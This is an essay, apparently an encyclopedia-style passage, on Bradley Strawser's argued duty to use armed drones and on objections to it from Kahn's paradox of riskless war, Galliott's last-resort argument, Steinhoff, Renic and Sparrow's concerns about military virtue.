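# Objections to Bradley Strawser's duty to use drones: asymmetry, military virtue and riskless war

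## What is the duty to use drones, and what older argument stands against it?

Armed drones are aircraft that a crew flies from the ground, often thousands of kilometres away. The United States has used them since 2001 in Afghanistan, Pakistan, Yemen and elsewhere, and philosophers who work on the ethics of war have argued about them for much of that time. Much of the argument is about the fact that an enemy who shoots down the aircraft does not kill the pilot.

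In 2010 the American philosopher Bradley Strawser based a moral duty on this fact. In "Moral Predators: The Duty to Employ Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles", published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, he argues that a military fighting a just war must use drones instead of crewed aircraft whenever drones do the job as well. Strawser had served eight years on active duty in the Air Force, including time as an anti-terrorism officer and as a philosophy teacher at the Air Force Academy, according to UConn Today's *Zeroing in on Drones*.

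Paul Kahn, a professor at Yale Law School, raised one major objection in 2002, before Strawser's article appeared. He argued that once a state completely protects its soldiers, they lose their justification for killing. Kahn called this the paradox of riskless warfare. If he is right, the protection drones give their operators, which Strawser values most, is also what makes using drones in war so hard to justify.

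### Just war theory and the equality of soldiers

Both arguments belong to just war theory, the moral theory of when and how a state may fight a war. The conditions for resort to war (*jus ad bellum*) include a just cause, harm in proportion to the good at stake, and last resort. Simpson (2015), in *Super Soldiers and Technological Asymmetry*, explains last resort as the requirement that a state first exhaust the other ways of reaching its legitimate aim. The rules for conduct in war (*jus in bello*) require soldiers to aim only at combatants and to do no more damage than they need to achieve their military purpose.

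Traditional theory keeps these two sets of rules apart. A soldier whose country has started an unjust war does no wrong merely by fighting in it, so long as he follows the rules of conduct, and he has the same right to kill as the soldier on the other side. This view is called the moral equality of combatants. Its best-known defender is Michael Walzer, and Lazar (2017) treats his *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) as the start of the contemporary debate. According to the review essay *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, Walzer holds that people lose the protection of their right to life when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers on both sides are threats, so both lose it. The law of war also treats both sides alike. The first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives combatants a right to take part in hostilities, and its preamble rules out any distinction based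 on the causes the parties fight for, as Lazar points out.

Jeff McMahan rejects this equality in *Killing in War* (2009). He argues that a person loses his rights by being responsible for an unjust threat, not merely by posing a threat. Suppose a robber draws a gun on a bank guard and the guard draws in reply. Each now threatens the other, but hardly anyone would say that the robber has gained a right to shoot in self-defence. The robber is liable to attack, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be attacked, while the guard keeps that right. McMahan thinks that soldiers who resist an aggressor are in the guard's position, and that an invader who kills them wrongs them even if he scrupulously follows the rules of conduct.

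### Kahn's paradox

Kahn's argument starts from the traditional view that ordinary soldiers are not guilty of the war they fight in. Kaempf's *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, which builds on the same premises, explains that soldiers face each other because their political leaders ordered them to, and that neither has personally wronged the other. They are responsible for how they fight, but not for the outbreak of the war. So the reason one soldier may kill another cannot be that the other deserves to die.

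Kahn bases soldiers' permission to kill each other on mutual danger. Each threatens the other's life, so each may kill in self-defence. Kaempf points out that this also explains why soldiers may not kill civilians or prisoners, who are unarmed and against whom no soldier can plead self-defence.

The state has a duty to protect the people it sends to fight, so it will look for every advantage that keeps them alive, such as longer range, better armour or higher altitude. None of these steps looks wrong on its own. Kaempf grants that perfectly even wars may exist only in theory, and that each side naturally tries to make a war uneven. But suppose the state succeeds completely, and the enemy soldier can no longer hurt anyone on its side. He has still done nothing to deserve death, and now he doesn't threaten any of the people who want to kill him. His moral position is then much like a civilian's,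 so by fulfilling its duty to protect its soldiers, the state has removed their permission to kill him.

Simpson calls the underlying condition a "fair fight" constraint. The label can mislead, because Kahn's claim is about what gives soldiers their licence to kill, and it does not require them to give each other an even chance of winning. On his view, soldiers with a large advantage keep that licence only as long as they still face some real danger.

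Kahn still allows the stronger state to police. As Simpson explains, a state at war tries to overwhelm the other side's power to fight, and it may direct force at any enemy combatant. A state that polices tries to arrest the culpable and put them on trial. It may use force only against people it reasonably suspects of wrongdoing, and it may kill only to stop an imminent threat to someone's life. A pilot at war may bomb an outpost whose occupants are endangering nobody at that moment, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect. Much of what armed drones do would fail the policing standard, including a strike on a militant commander at home in bed. Personal guilt also matters in policing, though it plays no part in a soldier's licence to kill.

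In 2002 the idea of a war without risk was plausible. According to Kaempf, NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo was the first war in which the US military suffered no combat deaths. In Afghanistan, 40 American soldiers died between October 2001 and the end of March 2002, eight of them in combat. Kaempf concedes that Kosovo has so far been the exception, and many more Americans died in the long occupations that followed. By August 2012 the United States had lost 1,961 military personnel in Afghanistan and 4,422 in Iraq. The United States thus came close to complete safety for whole armies in its opening campaigns but could not sustain it, while a drone crew on another continent is completely or almost completely safe on every mission.

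### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser starts with what a commander owes to a subordinate. His premise, which he calls the principle of unnecessary risk, is quoted in full by Olsthoorn (2022) in *Killing from a Safe Distance*. If a person X orders a person Y to achieve some "good goal G", then, other things being equal, X must choose a means that does not violate the demands of justice, does not make the world worse, and does not expose Y to "potentially lethal risk". X may expose Y to such a risk only if it helps to achieve G "in some way that cannot be gained via less risky means".

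The principle is modest and hard to deny, as an example shows. A patrol leader needs to know whether a pipe under a road contains a bomb. She can send a soldier or a small robot with a camera, and either will find out. If she sends the soldier, she wrongs him even if he comes back unhurt, because she risked his life for information the robot could have gotten without endangering anyone. If the pipe has flooded and the robot cannot get through, the soldier's risk serves a purpose, and the principle no longer rules out sending him.

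Strawser then argues for a general duty. Military and political leaders must protect "an agent engaged in a justified act" from harm as far as possible, so long as the protection does not interfere with the agent's ability to act justly. Drones give this protection. A commander who could destroy a legitimate target equally well with a drone or a crewed aircraft, but sends the crewed aircraft, exposes a pilot to danger without helping the mission. Leaders are therefore obliged to use drones. The commander owes this duty to the pilot, not to the enemy or the public, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to send the pilot.

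The general duty is wider than the principle it comes from, which rules out only needless *lethal* risk. The duty calls for protection from harm to the greatest extent possible, which, read literally, could require a government to spend almost anything for a small gain in a pilot's safety. The phrase "other things being equal" presumably blocks that result, but it doesn't specify how much expense a state may refuse. This question has mattered little in the debate over drones, since critics have seldom objected to their price.

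Strawser also appeals to history, writing that the drone is "an extension of a long historical trajectory" that has taken the warrior ever farther from his foe for his own protection. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014) quotes this passage and compares drones to cannon, artillery and cruise missiles, which most people already accept. Senior officers tend to agree. Olsthoorn reports that the US admiral Gary Roughead said, after a demonstration of a long-range gun, that he never wanted to see a sailor or a marine in a fair fight.

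These comparisons support the claim that drones are permissible, but Strawser needs the principle of unnecessary risk to get from there to a duty to use them. The comparisons also don't answer Kahn. He can accept that cannon and artillery were permissible, because gunners could usually expect someone to shoot back, and hold that something changes once attackers no longer face that risk. The cruise missile is the harder case for him, since the people who launch one may be as safe as a drone crew, and his argument would then count against those launches too.

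### What the duty depends on

Strawser's thesis is more qualified than his article's title. The duty holds only where the goal is good, so an army fighting an unjust war has neither a duty to use drones nor an excuse for using them. The particular action must also be justified, and an unlawful strike in a just war is wrong whatever aircraft carries it out. Strawser could therefore write in the *Guardian* in 2012, "I am not thereby defending current US drone policy", a line that the Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* quotes.

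The drone must also carry out the mission without a significant loss of capability. If a pilot above the target can see or hit something that a remote crew cannot, the pilot's risk serves the goal and is no longer unnecessary. Capability includes the ability to fight justly, so a drone that destroyed its targets more reliably but left its crew worse at telling fighters from civilians would not meet the condition.

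Strawser accepts these limits even when they count against drones. A blog essay, *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), discusses his reply to the complaint that people living under drones regard them as cowardly, and that this loses the "hearts and minds" a campaign needs. His first answer is "So be it". He then concedes that if studies proved the damage real, the military should not use drones. The reviewer thinks he should have stopped at the first answer. But the concession follows from his own principle, because if flying crewed aircraft won over a population whose support the war depended on, the pilots' risk would achieve something that safer means could not.

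### The evidence on accuracy

The duty lapses if drones are worse at sparing civilians, so Strawser needed evidence that they are not. According to the *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"*, he cited statistics in which drones killed far fewer civilians for each combatant than conventional forces did. He added that drones fly lower than crewed aircraft and should therefore aim better. He also pointed to a missile whose manufacturer advertised "urban warfare precision" and which the operator can redirect or call off after launch if the situation changes. He expected better conduct from the crews too. People in no personal danger are less tempted to shoot too soon, and because the military can record everything the crews do, officers and lawyers could in principle oversee each decision to kill.

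A manufacturer's description of its own missile is weak evidence. The point about altitude is stronger, as the Kosovo air campaign shows. The campaign killed about 500 civilians and, as Olsthoorn notes, nobody on NATO's side. Only about 35 percent of the bombs and missiles were "smart", and the military ethicist Martin Cook remarked that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. With crewed aircraft, commanders sometimes had to trade the safety of pilots against the safety of people on the ground. A drone can fly low and slow and send back detailed images without exposing a pilot to enemy fire. Olsthoorn concludes that insisting on crewed aircraft because their crews accept danger may raise the risk to both pilots and civilians, just to prove the pilots' valour.

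Later counts are less encouraging than the early statistics. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked reported strikes, estimated that American drones killed 2,515 to 4,026 people in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018, including 424 to 969 civilians. Civilians made up about a sixth of the dead by the low figures and about a quarter by the high ones. The ranges are wide because few reporters could reach the areas where the strikes took place and observers disagreed about who was a civilian.

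Totals of this kind cannot settle whether a drone spares more civilians than a crewed aircraft would against the same target, which is the comparison relevant to Strawser's principle. Comparing drones with conventional forces in general does not settle it either, since those forces often fight in different places and for different purposes. Olsthoorn also objects that governments use drones where they would never send a crewed aircraft, for targeted killing in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen with which they are not at war. The alternative to a drone strike there may be no strike, and compared with no strike a drone kills more civilians. Strawser can reply that his principle only ranks the means to a goal that is already justified, and does not support an attack that nobody would otherwise have made. The reply is sound, but it makes the campaigns that produced most of the data poor evidence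 for the duty, so the case for accuracy rests mainly on the physical reasons for expecting drones to aim well.

### Strawser's six objections, and Kahn's

Strawser answered six objections in advance: that drones will lead to autonomous weapons, that they will cause unlawful killing, that they put an unusual strain on operators who kill from a desk and then go home, that they encourage targeted killing, that they make combat unjustly asymmetrical, and that they make war easier to start. Several of his answers separate the aircraft from how it is used. For example, he would ban fully autonomous weapons but keep drones, and he treats targeted killing as a question of policy. In response to the strain on operators, he suggests moving them into the theatre of war. This would expose them to some danger, which his principle allows only if the move makes them better at their work.

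Strawser and Kahn disagree about asymmetry. Strawser argues that a soldier with a just cause owes an unjust enemy no exposure to risk. He assumes that the strike is already a "justified act" and asks who should bear its dangers. Kahn holds that a strike in war cannot be justified at all without danger on both sides, so the duty to protect the person carrying it out never arises. Anyone who follows McMahan can easily resist Kahn's argument, because McMahan bases the permission to kill on the enemy's responsibility for an unjust threat, not on mutual risk. Simpson thinks a version of Kahn's paradox survives even on McMahan's view, because an enemy who can barely threaten anyone gives little ground for killing him in defence.

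## Can a fight be so one-sided that killing is no longer justified?

Strawser thinks that a soldier with a just cause never owes the enemy a fair fight. As he states the objection, the side flying drones "literally does not take any life-or-death risks", while the other side bears all the danger. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* quotes his reply that a just combatant has "no chivalrous reason" to make the fight more equal and is right to make himself safer.

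Suppose forty raiders have crossed a border, burned several villages and returned to their camp, where they are resting before the next raid. There are no civilians nearby. The state they attacked could send infantry, who would destroy the camp but probably lose five soldiers. It could send a crewed jet, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the pilot. Or it could send a drone, which would do the same damage as the jet while its crew stayed safe two thousand kilometres away. Strawser would permit the drone strike and say the state owes it to its pilots to send the drone instead of the jet. On his view, it should send infantry only if they could do something the drone could not, such as free hostages.

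Kahn, who holds that soldiers may kill each other because they are in mutual danger, would judge the attacks differently. The infantry may attack because they and the raiders endanger each other. The jet is a borderline case, since its pilot is barely at risk. The drone crew may not attack unless the raiders endanger other soldiers on the crew's side. Many officers would be surprised to see the jet and the drone treated so differently, since the dominant view in the military, according to Olsthoorn, is that using unmanned systems is not very different from bombing from a high altitude.

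### Killing in defence of other people

Strawser's reply relies on McMahan's claim that soldiers on opposite sides are not moral equals. In *Walking the Tightrope of Just War*, Strawser describes that claim as a revisionist challenge to what has long been the standard view. If McMahan is correct, the raiders cannot complain that the drone crew is out of reach, because they never had a right to shoot at the crew.

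McMahan (2012) answered Kahn in the foreword to *Killing by Remote Control*, a collection of essays that Strawser edited. He reads Kahn as allowing a soldier to kill to defend himself or his comrades, and as treating any contribution to the aims of the war as morally incidental. A defender of drones might reply that when a country is under attack, all its citizens are under some threat, including its drone crews. That reply might cover the raiders' camp, but not a state that aids an ally or intervenes to stop a massacre abroad, because nobody was threatening its soldiers before they got involved.

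Intervention is the hardest case for Kahn's principle. Suppose foreign troops arrive to stop a militia from killing unarmed villagers. Under Kahn's principle, the troops might have to wait until the militia attacks them, and McMahan points out that the militia could then prevent them from ever using force by ignoring them. This problem arises whether the troops use rifles or drones. Kahn does allow intervention when the parties are already using force against each other symmetrically, but this condition seems to rule out stopping a genocide against people who cannot resist. McMahan concludes that a theory with this result cannot be the right account of killing in war.

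Kahn could let soldiers kill in defence of anyone, not only themselves and their comrades. This change would be sensible, but he would have to give up the paradox. The danger to the next village would then justify the attack on the camp, and that danger is the same whether the attacker is crawling up the hill or sitting in another country. He would also struggle to keep the two sides equal, since he would need to say which threats to third parties are wrongful.

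McMahan also discusses a line from Walzer's 1999 essay on Kosovo, "You can't kill unless you are prepared to die," and finds the passage obscure. If Walzer was complaining that NATO treated Serbian soldiers as expendable, the same complaint applies to anyone who tries to kill an enemy in war. Walzer may have meant only that soldiers must not make themselves safer by shifting the danger onto civilians. McMahan largely agrees, but he adds that civilians who collaborate with wrongdoers may be liable to some harm, and that the people an intervention is meant to save may have to share some of its risks.

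Asa Kasher, another contributor to *Killing by Remote Control*, is more permissive. According to van der Linden's (2015) review of the collection, Kasher thinks that using drones to reduce the risk to soldiers may be justified even if more civilians die as a result. Strawser does not need this claim, because the duty he defends applies only when the drone is as good as the alternative at sparing civilians.

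### Galliott's argument from last resort

In *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, the Australian philosopher Jai Galliott (2012) argues that the moral equality of combatants is harder to overturn than Strawser supposes. He also argues that if the asymmetry between two sides "reaches a certain level", the stronger side may no longer be justified in resorting to war, and some form of policing may be its only option.

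Simpson explains that the argument depends on the principle of last resort. A state with an enormous technological advantage will typically have at least one other possible way to redress the aggression against it, so full-scale combat will seldom, if ever, be its last resort.

Strawser's fair-fight reply does not answer this, because it concerns what a just combatant owes an unjust one, and Galliott doubts that the stronger side is fighting a just war at all. Proving that soldiers are not moral equals would not help Strawser either, because McMahan's followers can also accept the requirement of last resort. In the invented case, Galliott would consider whether the state had alternatives to force before considering its choice of weapon. If it could have stopped the raids by guarding the border or getting the neighbouring government to arrest the raiders, it should have done so. Sending infantry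 would then be just as wrong as sending the drone, even though the infantry would take casualties.

But military power does not always bring peaceful alternatives. A drone makes it easy to kill the raiders, but it does not make their government more willing to hand them over. Other advantages do help, since a rich state can afford more border guards and a state that can shoot down incoming rockets has more time to negotiate. The size of the gap between the two sides therefore matters less than whether the stronger side has a workable alternative. A government has to establish that case by case, and Galliott's "certain level" of asymmetry gives it little help in doing so.

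Even if Galliott is right, his argument does not refute Strawser's duty, which applies only where force is already justified. But the duty would then rarely apply to the United States and other powerful countries, which are the most able to keep their drone crews out of the enemy's reach.

Galliott returned to the debate later in 2012 with "Closing with Completeness", an article in the same journal. In his 2015 book *Military Robots*, he argues that any duty to use such weapons comes from the military's contract with the state. On that account, what a government owes its pilots depends on the terms on which they serve. But the people under the drone never agreed to that contract, so it cannot determine what the government or its pilots owe them.

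### Would policing be any better?

Kahn and Galliott both turn to policing when war is ruled out. Simpson has some sympathy with Kahn, but he thinks policing often fails as an alternative. He imagines enemy forces massed in a camp near a state's border that have not yet attacked. An army could strike first, but the police could not, just as they could not bomb a building across the street even if everyone inside was planning a killing spree. They would have to wait for the violence to start or go in and try to make arrests.

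Either choice could lead to more deaths than a strike on the camp. Simpson points out that weaker forces have often gone to war against hopeless odds, so people who know they are outmatched may not surrender. If one side is trying to make arrests while the other is fighting a war, the conflict may last longer and kill more people on both sides.

Policing would also endanger the state's forces, although their safety was supposed to be the reason for requiring it. The raiders cannot threaten those forces while they attack from a distance, but can shoot officers who walk into the camp to make arrests. Kahn's argument thus implies that the stronger side must give up its protection because it is so well protected, a demand Simpson calls "almost perverse" when the weaker side is the aggressor. He thinks it would be more reasonable to require arrests if much better body armour let soldiers enter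 the camp and make them with almost no danger to themselves. Drones do not make this possible, because they cannot take prisoners.

Simpson also objects that when the stronger state is the aggressor, saying it may only police its victims treats it as the police and them as criminals, even though it has no right to use force against them at all.

McMahan makes the line between war and policing less sharp. He thinks a state could justify killing al-Qaeda members in a remote refuge as police action if it could not reasonably arrest and try them. Critics reply that police may kill only when a threat is imminent. McMahan answers that imminence is a stand-in for probability and necessity. Most threats that are not imminent are unlikely to be carried out or leave time for some other response, but a committed terrorist whom local authorities protect may be an exception. If McMahan is right, even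 the policing standard might permit some drone strikes on people who are not attacking anyone. The standard would then also rely heavily on officials' predictions, which are much harder to check than whether a suspect is pointing a gun.

Simpson claims that Kahn's paradox survives on McMahan's view, which he takes to allow killing only in self-defence against an imminent threat. But McMahan does not require imminence, and he also counts threats to other people. The raiders cannot hurt the drone crew, but they can still burn another village. Simpson's conclusion holds where the enemy has become nearly harmless to everyone. In that case nobody needs to kill him, whether by drone or on foot.

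Safety can still change what a crew ought to do. McMahan notes that drones can watch a place for a long time before anyone decides whether to strike. Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, argue that soldiers in such conditions should get difficult decisions right more often, and may be to blame for mistakes that would be excusable in soldiers under fire. A crew that is unsure who is in the camp can wait without endangering itself, but waiting may endanger the villagers or friendly troops, especially if there won't be another chance to strike.

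### What Steinhoff objects to

The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff wrote the chapter "Killing Them Safely" in Strawser's collection. According to the Toronto Review of Books' *Drones in Theory and in Practice*, he argues that using drones is not intrinsically wrong, but that the imbalance of power they create is alarming, partly because it seems to justify terrorist acts by the weaker side.

According to Van der Linden's review, Steinhoff thinks the most serious problem with drones is that they are the latest instance of a military asymmetry between "racist and imperialist whites" and everyone else. Steinhoff suggests that people who live under drones may feel that their attackers treat them "like cockroaches on the receiving side of pest control". Van der Linden notes that no other author in the book places drone warfare in this global political context.

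Later writers disagree about how to classify Steinhoff. Simpson lists him with Kahn and Galliott among those who think that a large gap in fighting power greatly limits when the stronger side may kill. Rebera and Wood cite him for "a different set of concerns". The Toronto review fits Rebera and Wood's description better, because if drones are not intrinsically wrong, the crew's safety cannot by itself make a killing wrong. Neither review reports whether he accepts Kahn's premise about mutual risk or Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk, so they do not settle how much he agrees with either. In the invented case, he would presumably not condemn the strike just because the crew was safe. He would care about which state was flying the drone, over whose country, and what the people there might do in return.

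The point about terrorism could mean that asymmetry causes terrorism or that it justifies it. A population that cannot reach the soldiers attacking it may turn on civilians, whom it can reach. Simpson also thinks that extreme asymmetry pushes weaker groups towards terrorism. If so, a government has a practical reason to hold back. The claim that asymmetry *justifies* terrorism is much stronger, since it implies that people who cannot reach a legitimate target may attack an illegitimate one. The raiders in the camp could hardly make this claim, because they started the violence. People with a just cause and no way to hit back at the drones would have a stronger complaint, but the civilians they attacked would still have done nothing to become liable to attack.

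If Steinhoff is right that drones are not wrong in themselves, opponents have to object to their effects. Van der Linden (2016), in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*, thinks that the harmful legal, moral and political effects of drone warfare, particularly targeted killing, are serious enough to support a case for an international ban. He adds that showing killing by drone to be inherently immoral would strengthen the case.

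Strawser does not seem to have published a direct reply to Galliott or Steinhoff. The closest he comes is his introduction to the collection, where, Van der Linden reports, he separates the question of whether remote killing is intrinsically wrong from the question of whether states' actual use of drones raises insurmountable moral problems. He summarises objections of both kinds and again defends the duty to use drones. This distinction would let him accept much of what Steinhoff says about imperial power and still hold that a just army should use drones. It is a weaker answer to Galliott, who thinks that a very powerful state will rarely have a just war to fight.

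### Campaigns fought only by drone

In his 2020 book *Asymmetric Killing*, Neil Renic restates the objection more narrowly. According to a summary by IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute, he is concerned with war in which one party faces almost no physical risk "across the full scope of a conflict zone". He compares sniping and crewed bombing with American campaigns that rely entirely on drones.

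Kahn's argument avoids an easy objection if it is applied to a whole campaign rather than a single attack. A hidden sniper may be safe when he fires, but hardly anyone thinks this alone makes the shot wrong. His side still has soldiers whom the enemy can kill, and his shot may protect them. The same is true of a drone crew that supports infantry. If the state fights only with drones, the crew can no longer claim to be protecting comrades in that campaign.

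But a conflict zone can be hard to define. McMahan mentions drone strikes on Taliban fighters in their safe havens, including remote areas of Pakistan. A campaign there might look riskless on its own, but the same fighters could cross the border and attack American troops in Afghanistan. If a drone-only campaign protects civilians, McMahan's argument about defending others also applies to it, as it does to a single strike.

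The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Asymmetric Killing* calls the book thoughtful but accuses Renic of conflating asymmetry with moral wrongness and of exaggerating how much technology influences its users. The first charge is fair if the case against a campaign rests only on the attackers' safety. Renic would have a stronger case against a campaign whose targets threatened hardly anyone, but that case would rest mostly on the lack of a threat.

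### When drone crews are in danger

All these arguments assume that the enemy cannot reach the crew. This was nearly true in 2011, when a crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada flew the drone that killed Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen. The crew's safety came from the enemy's weakness rather than any legal protection. *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* points out that a drone pilot is a legitimate target even at a base inside the United States, and that an enemy could also attack the aircraft, its runways or its communications. A major power could attempt all of these attacks.

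Drone crews closer to the fighting have been in more danger. Rebera and Wood note that some units in Afghanistan flew drones from forward bases, where they could come under mortar fire during a mission. Both sides use drones in Ukraine, and Rebera and Wood describe Ukrainian pilots near the front as being at "near constant risk of lethal harm". Many fly small first-person-view drones, steering through a camera on the aircraft, and work alongside other frontline troops. Ukraine has also used commercial drones that cost a few hundred dollars at most.

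Kahn's objection does not apply to drone pilots working close to the front, because the enemy can kill them too. Strawser also cannot assume that a drone is always the safest choice, since these pilots may be in more danger than a gun crew several kilometres behind the front. If artillery could destroy the same target equally well without endangering more civilians, the principle of unnecessary risk would require the commander to use the guns.

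## Does killing from safety undermine military virtue?

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, is concerned with how protecting soldiers so well affects the army itself, whereas Kahn and Galliott ask what a well-protected army may do to its enemies. In *War without virtue?* (2013), a chapter of Strawser's collection *Killing by Remote Control*, he argues that flying drones from another continent threatens the martial virtues, the character traits that armed forces expect of a good soldier. He discusses courage, loyalty, honour and mercy.

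### Why armed forces train character

Armies have many rules, but soldiers have to interpret them before applying them, and in battle they may not have time to work through a complicated set. Sparrow thinks that good habits are therefore the best way to make soldiers respect the values behind the rules. He is wary of what armed forces say about their own ethics, since they also want recruits and public support, but he points out that these claims could hardly win support unless many soldiers believed them.

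A virtue in this sense is more than a tendency to do the right thing. A courageous person overcomes fear in the right spirit and with attention to the circumstances, and also responds in characteristic ways to courage and cowardice in others. A drone operator could therefore act as a courageous or merciful soldier would and still lack the virtue.

Virtues also need practice. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, points out that people become honest by repeatedly telling the truth. She fears that automated methods of war will cause a "moral deskilling" of soldiers, who would get less practice in using force ethically. She says that whether a particular technology has this effect is an empirical question.

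### Courage without danger

A crash or a misfiring missile cannot hurt an operator who is thousands of kilometres away. Sparrow argues that an operator with nothing to fear has no need for physical courage and no chance to develop it. He considers this effect almost unique to drones, because bombers can crash and artillery crews can come under fire. He allows for exceptions because the telegraph had already let a few people take part in wars from beyond the enemy's reach.

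*Drones, courage, and military culture* (2015) concedes that ordering a cruise missile strike based on satellite photographs may be no riskier than firing a missile from a drone. But the crews of most other long-range weapons, unlike drone operators, could still end up on a dangerous mission.

Moral courage is the willingness to do what is right despite the social or personal consequences. In 2013 Sparrow doubted that drone operators needed much of it. Surgeons and ambulance drivers also make life-and-death decisions, and deciding to kill takes moral courage only if a person is reluctant to do it. The evidence about operators' reluctance was mostly anecdotal at the time. Some reports described operators with post-traumatic stress disorder, while others described eager crews whose trainers had to remind them that they were killing people and not just "shooting electrons". His doubt applies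 at least as much to gunners and bomber crews, who usually see less of the people they kill.

### Loyalty without sacrifice

Sparrow defines loyalty as a willingness to bear risks and make sacrifices for a group or institution. Soldiers in battle need it from each other, because few people would risk their lives beside comrades who might abandon them. Drone operators work alongside others, but a colleague's failure will not get them killed. Even a crew that destroys an enemy just in time to save troops on the ground has shown no bravery and suffered little hardship. Operators may work long hours or turn down better jobs out of loyalty to the air force, but civilians do the same for their employers.

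Drones differ less from other weapons here, since bomber and artillery crews also fight for people they never meet. But unlike a drone crew, a B-52 crew flying beyond the range of enemy defences depends on other people's diligence to keep its own bombs from killing it.

This account makes sacrifice part of loyalty, so almost by definition operators can show little of it. Rebera and Wood answer that basic training also teaches loyalty to the regiment, the army and the constitution, which a soldier can defend from any distance. Olsthoorn, in *Ethics for Drone Operators*, questions whether armies should want so much of the traditional loyalty to the group, since it also leads soldiers to commit abuses and cover them up. He would prefer soldiers to be loyal to a professional ethic. Operators are well placed for this because they can consider the interests of local civilians at no extra risk to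 themselves.

### Honour without an enemy's respect

A sense of honour is a concern for how well one lives up to one's ideals. Sparrow thinks it helps soldiers obey the rules of conduct and resist temptations such as looting and rape. Drone operators can have such ideals too, and may behave better than soldiers on the ground because they are less frightened and angry. But if behaving well is easier for them, they have less reason to cultivate honour.

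Honour also depends on the judgement of other people. A soldier measures himself against his comrades, but comrades who do the same questionable thing are poor judges of it. Soldiers in the field can also consider how they appear to the enemy and to the people they fight among. Drone operators meet neither group, but nor does anyone else who fires a long-range weapon from outside the country where the war is fought.

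US Defence Secretary Leon Panetta planned a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators that would have ranked above the Bronze Star and the Purple Heart. The plan caused an uproar, and the Pentagon dropped it in April 2013. Sparrow takes this as a sign that much of the public, and part of the military, does not believe operators are really at war. Olsthoorn notes that by 2016 the Pentagon had decided to make operators eligible for honours similar to those for pilots who flew over Iraq and Afghanistan.

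Many people feel there is something dishonourable about killing a person seen on a video screen who cannot shoot back. Sparrow calls this intuition powerful but "remarkably hard to unpack". He refuses to defend it on grounds of chivalry, because war is not a game and commanders should seek any advantage that keeps their soldiers alive.

He suspects instead that the intuition about drones reflects a concern like the one behind the bans on nerve gas and expanding bullets. Either might be the best weapon in some battle, but the law of war bans both because allowing them would do more harm overall. As long as going into battle takes courage, soldiers will fight only for causes they believe are worth it, so there might be many more wars if fighting took no courage.

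Sparrow admits that soldiers have often believed in bad causes. Millions of Germans fought bravely in a war of aggression between 1939 and 1945. Danger also deters people from fighting for good causes, such as stopping a massacre abroad. The conjecture counts against drones only if danger prevents more bad wars than good ones, and Sparrow gives no evidence that it does. Even if he is right, an operator who fires at a legitimate target has not necessarily acted dishonourably.

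Strawser had already criticised this kind of reasoning in "Moral Predators". According to Sparrow, Strawser objected that the reasoning would require states to give up every weapon that creates a large asymmetry, and that it relies on doubtful predictions. Sparrow replies that he has in mind arms control between states, not one state disarming alone.

### Mercy through a screen

Mercy means sparing, out of compassion, someone whom one could justifiably kill. Sparrow sees two obstacles to it, the first of which is organisational. Because a drone crew can safely wait, officers and officials elsewhere have time to join in the decision. If the crew only carries out what others have decided, it has little opportunity to be merciful.

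The second is that compassion responds to a particular person, and a video feed may not convey enough of that person. Better cameras might solve this, but Sparrow also raises the more radical view that no image, however sharp, could support real compassion. He finds this plausible but does not defend it.

Like drone operators, bomber crews and gunners cannot show mercy, because they seldom see anyone to spare. Drones differ because they let operators watch terrified people die. Sparrow fears that operators may eventually become callous if they watch such scenes while their relation to the victims is too abstract for mercy.

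The radical view is hard to accept. Rebera and Wood point out that people feel compassion for victims of war and disease whom they have never seen or heard. Olsthoorn recalls that the writer Robert Graves, serving in the First World War, decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was bathing. The man did not know Graves was there, so their only connection was that Graves could see him. If that was enough for compassion, Sparrow would have to explain why seeing a man directly differs so much from seeing him on a good screen.

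### How much does Sparrow claim?

Sparrow allows that commanders may be morally required to seek the greatest possible advantage, even if there is little honour in the victory, and he does not conclude that drones are unethical. In his later chapter he writes that there is "a very large gap indeed" between his argument and the conclusion that armies should abandon drones.

He also does not expect drones to replace soldiers on the ground. Occupying territory and winning over a population both take troops, and so far drones have mostly flown against enemies who could not contest the air. This adds to his worry, because armies will still need the martial virtues but may no longer have them. Drone operators will make up a growing share of the people who see active service. Other soldiers may then find it harder to take the old ideals seriously, and people who prize courage may stop enlisting.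 Armies could try to preserve the virtues through training, but he expects them to cut exercises that don't help them fight.

This is a prediction about military culture, and history gives it only limited support. Rebera and Wood note that a church council condemned the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers" in 1139, and that soldiers remained brave and merciful after the crossbow, the rifle and the aeroplane. Sparrow grants that military cultures have adapted to new weapons "without obvious catastrophe", but he can reply that those weapons left most soldiers in some danger.

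He also considers the reply closest to Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk. On this view, if drones save the lives of soldiers and civilians, then "so much the worse for the virtues!" A soldier may gladly give up the chance to be brave in exchange for keeping his legs. Civilians in a war zone may prefer a careful technician with an accurate weapon to a warrior with a less accurate one.

Sparrow sees "some force" in this reply, but he answers that warrior codes developed over many wars and restrain young men whom their governments send to kill strangers. He argues that before an army gives up these codes, it should be very confident that something else would restrain its soldiers equally well. In his 2015 chapter, he adds that soldiers with martial courage may understand truths about war that technicians would miss.

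None of this gives a commander a reason to put a pilot in danger on a particular day, since one more drone mission will hardly change an army's character, though thousands might. Strawser's principle forbids means that make the world worse, so if someone showed that relying on drones made ground troops less restrained, he would have to take that effect seriously. Sparrow gives reasons to expect it but no evidence that it has happened.

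### Kirkpatrick and the meaning of martial courage

Strawser seems to have said little about the virtues himself. Truthdig's *'There's No Downside' to Drones, Philosopher Says* reports that he regards drone pilots as models of "intellectual bravery" and "moral courage". An article from the Naval Postgraduate School, where he taught, lists courage among the questions in his collection and quotes him as saying that the book "just kind of opens the debate".

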